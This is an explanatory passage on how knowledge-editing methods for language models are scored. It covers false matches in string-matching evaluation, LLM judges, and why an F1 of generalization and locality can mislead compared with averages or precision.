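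Searching generated text for the expected answer is closest to how people use a model, but it can produce false matches. Given the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", for which the expected answer was Rome, one model wrote about the Italian Parliament and was marked correct because it later said that De Gasperi was born in Rome. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that such false matches became more common in answers longer than about 30 tokens. They inflated the retrieval editor's score in particular. At 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the human raters on 91.7 percent of the CounterFact answers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, used as a judge, agreed on 95.5 percent, but the smaller Mistral-7B agreed on only 64.7 percent, so a model can judge answers better than string matching only if it is capable enough.

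### Combining generalization and locality in one score

A single number makes it easier to rank editors, and the way of averaging affects the ranking. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* averages reliability, generalization and locality in its main table, but uses an F1 score for its plot of the tradeoff. With generalization $G$ and locality $L$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2GL}{G + L}$$

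Like the combined CounterFact score, F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either generalization or locality is low. With Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, GRACE scored 2.29 percent on generalization and 99.99 percent on locality, and T-Patcher scored 27.29 and 79.78 percent. GRACE is slightly ahead on the plain average of all three requirements, at 67.4 percent against 65.3, but T-Patcher is far ahead on F1, at 40.7 percent against 4.5.

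A harmonic mean still can't show which requirement an editor does poorly on. Meng and colleagues gave ordinary fine-tuning and its limited version nearly the same combined score on GPT-2 XL, 65.1 and 66.9 percent, although ordinary fine-tuning damages nearby subjects and the limited version fails on paraphrases. Pooling all the questions into one accuracy can be worse. When Pohl and colleagues scored RippleEdits by generated text, the unedited GPT-J got 54.3 percent, higher than any editor. RippleEdits deliberately includes questions that the unedited model answers correctly, so an editor can lose more points on those than it gains on the new facts.

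The F1 score is also lenient because its components are. In the information-theoretic paper, generalization and locality both count an answer token as correct if it is among the model's five most likely tokens. For Montesquieu, "French" can therefore drop from first place to fifth without lowering the locality score.

The paper takes the name by analogy from classification, where F1 combines recall and precision. Generalization corresponds to recall, because it is the share of in-scope inputs where the edit takes effect. Locality corresponds less well to precision. Precision is the share of changed answers that should have changed, while locality is the share of out-of-scope answers that stayed the same. In classification that quantity is called specificity, which is also the other common name for locality in editing research.

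The difference matters because most inputs are outside the scope of any edit. Suppose an edit has 100 inputs in its scope and 10,000 outside it, with 90 percent generalization and 99 percent locality. It correctly changes 90 answers and wrongly changes 100, so its precision is 47 percent. At the same rates, with a million inputs outside the scope, it wrongly changes 10,000 answers and its precision is below 1 percent. The F1 score of generalization and locality is 94 percent in both cases.
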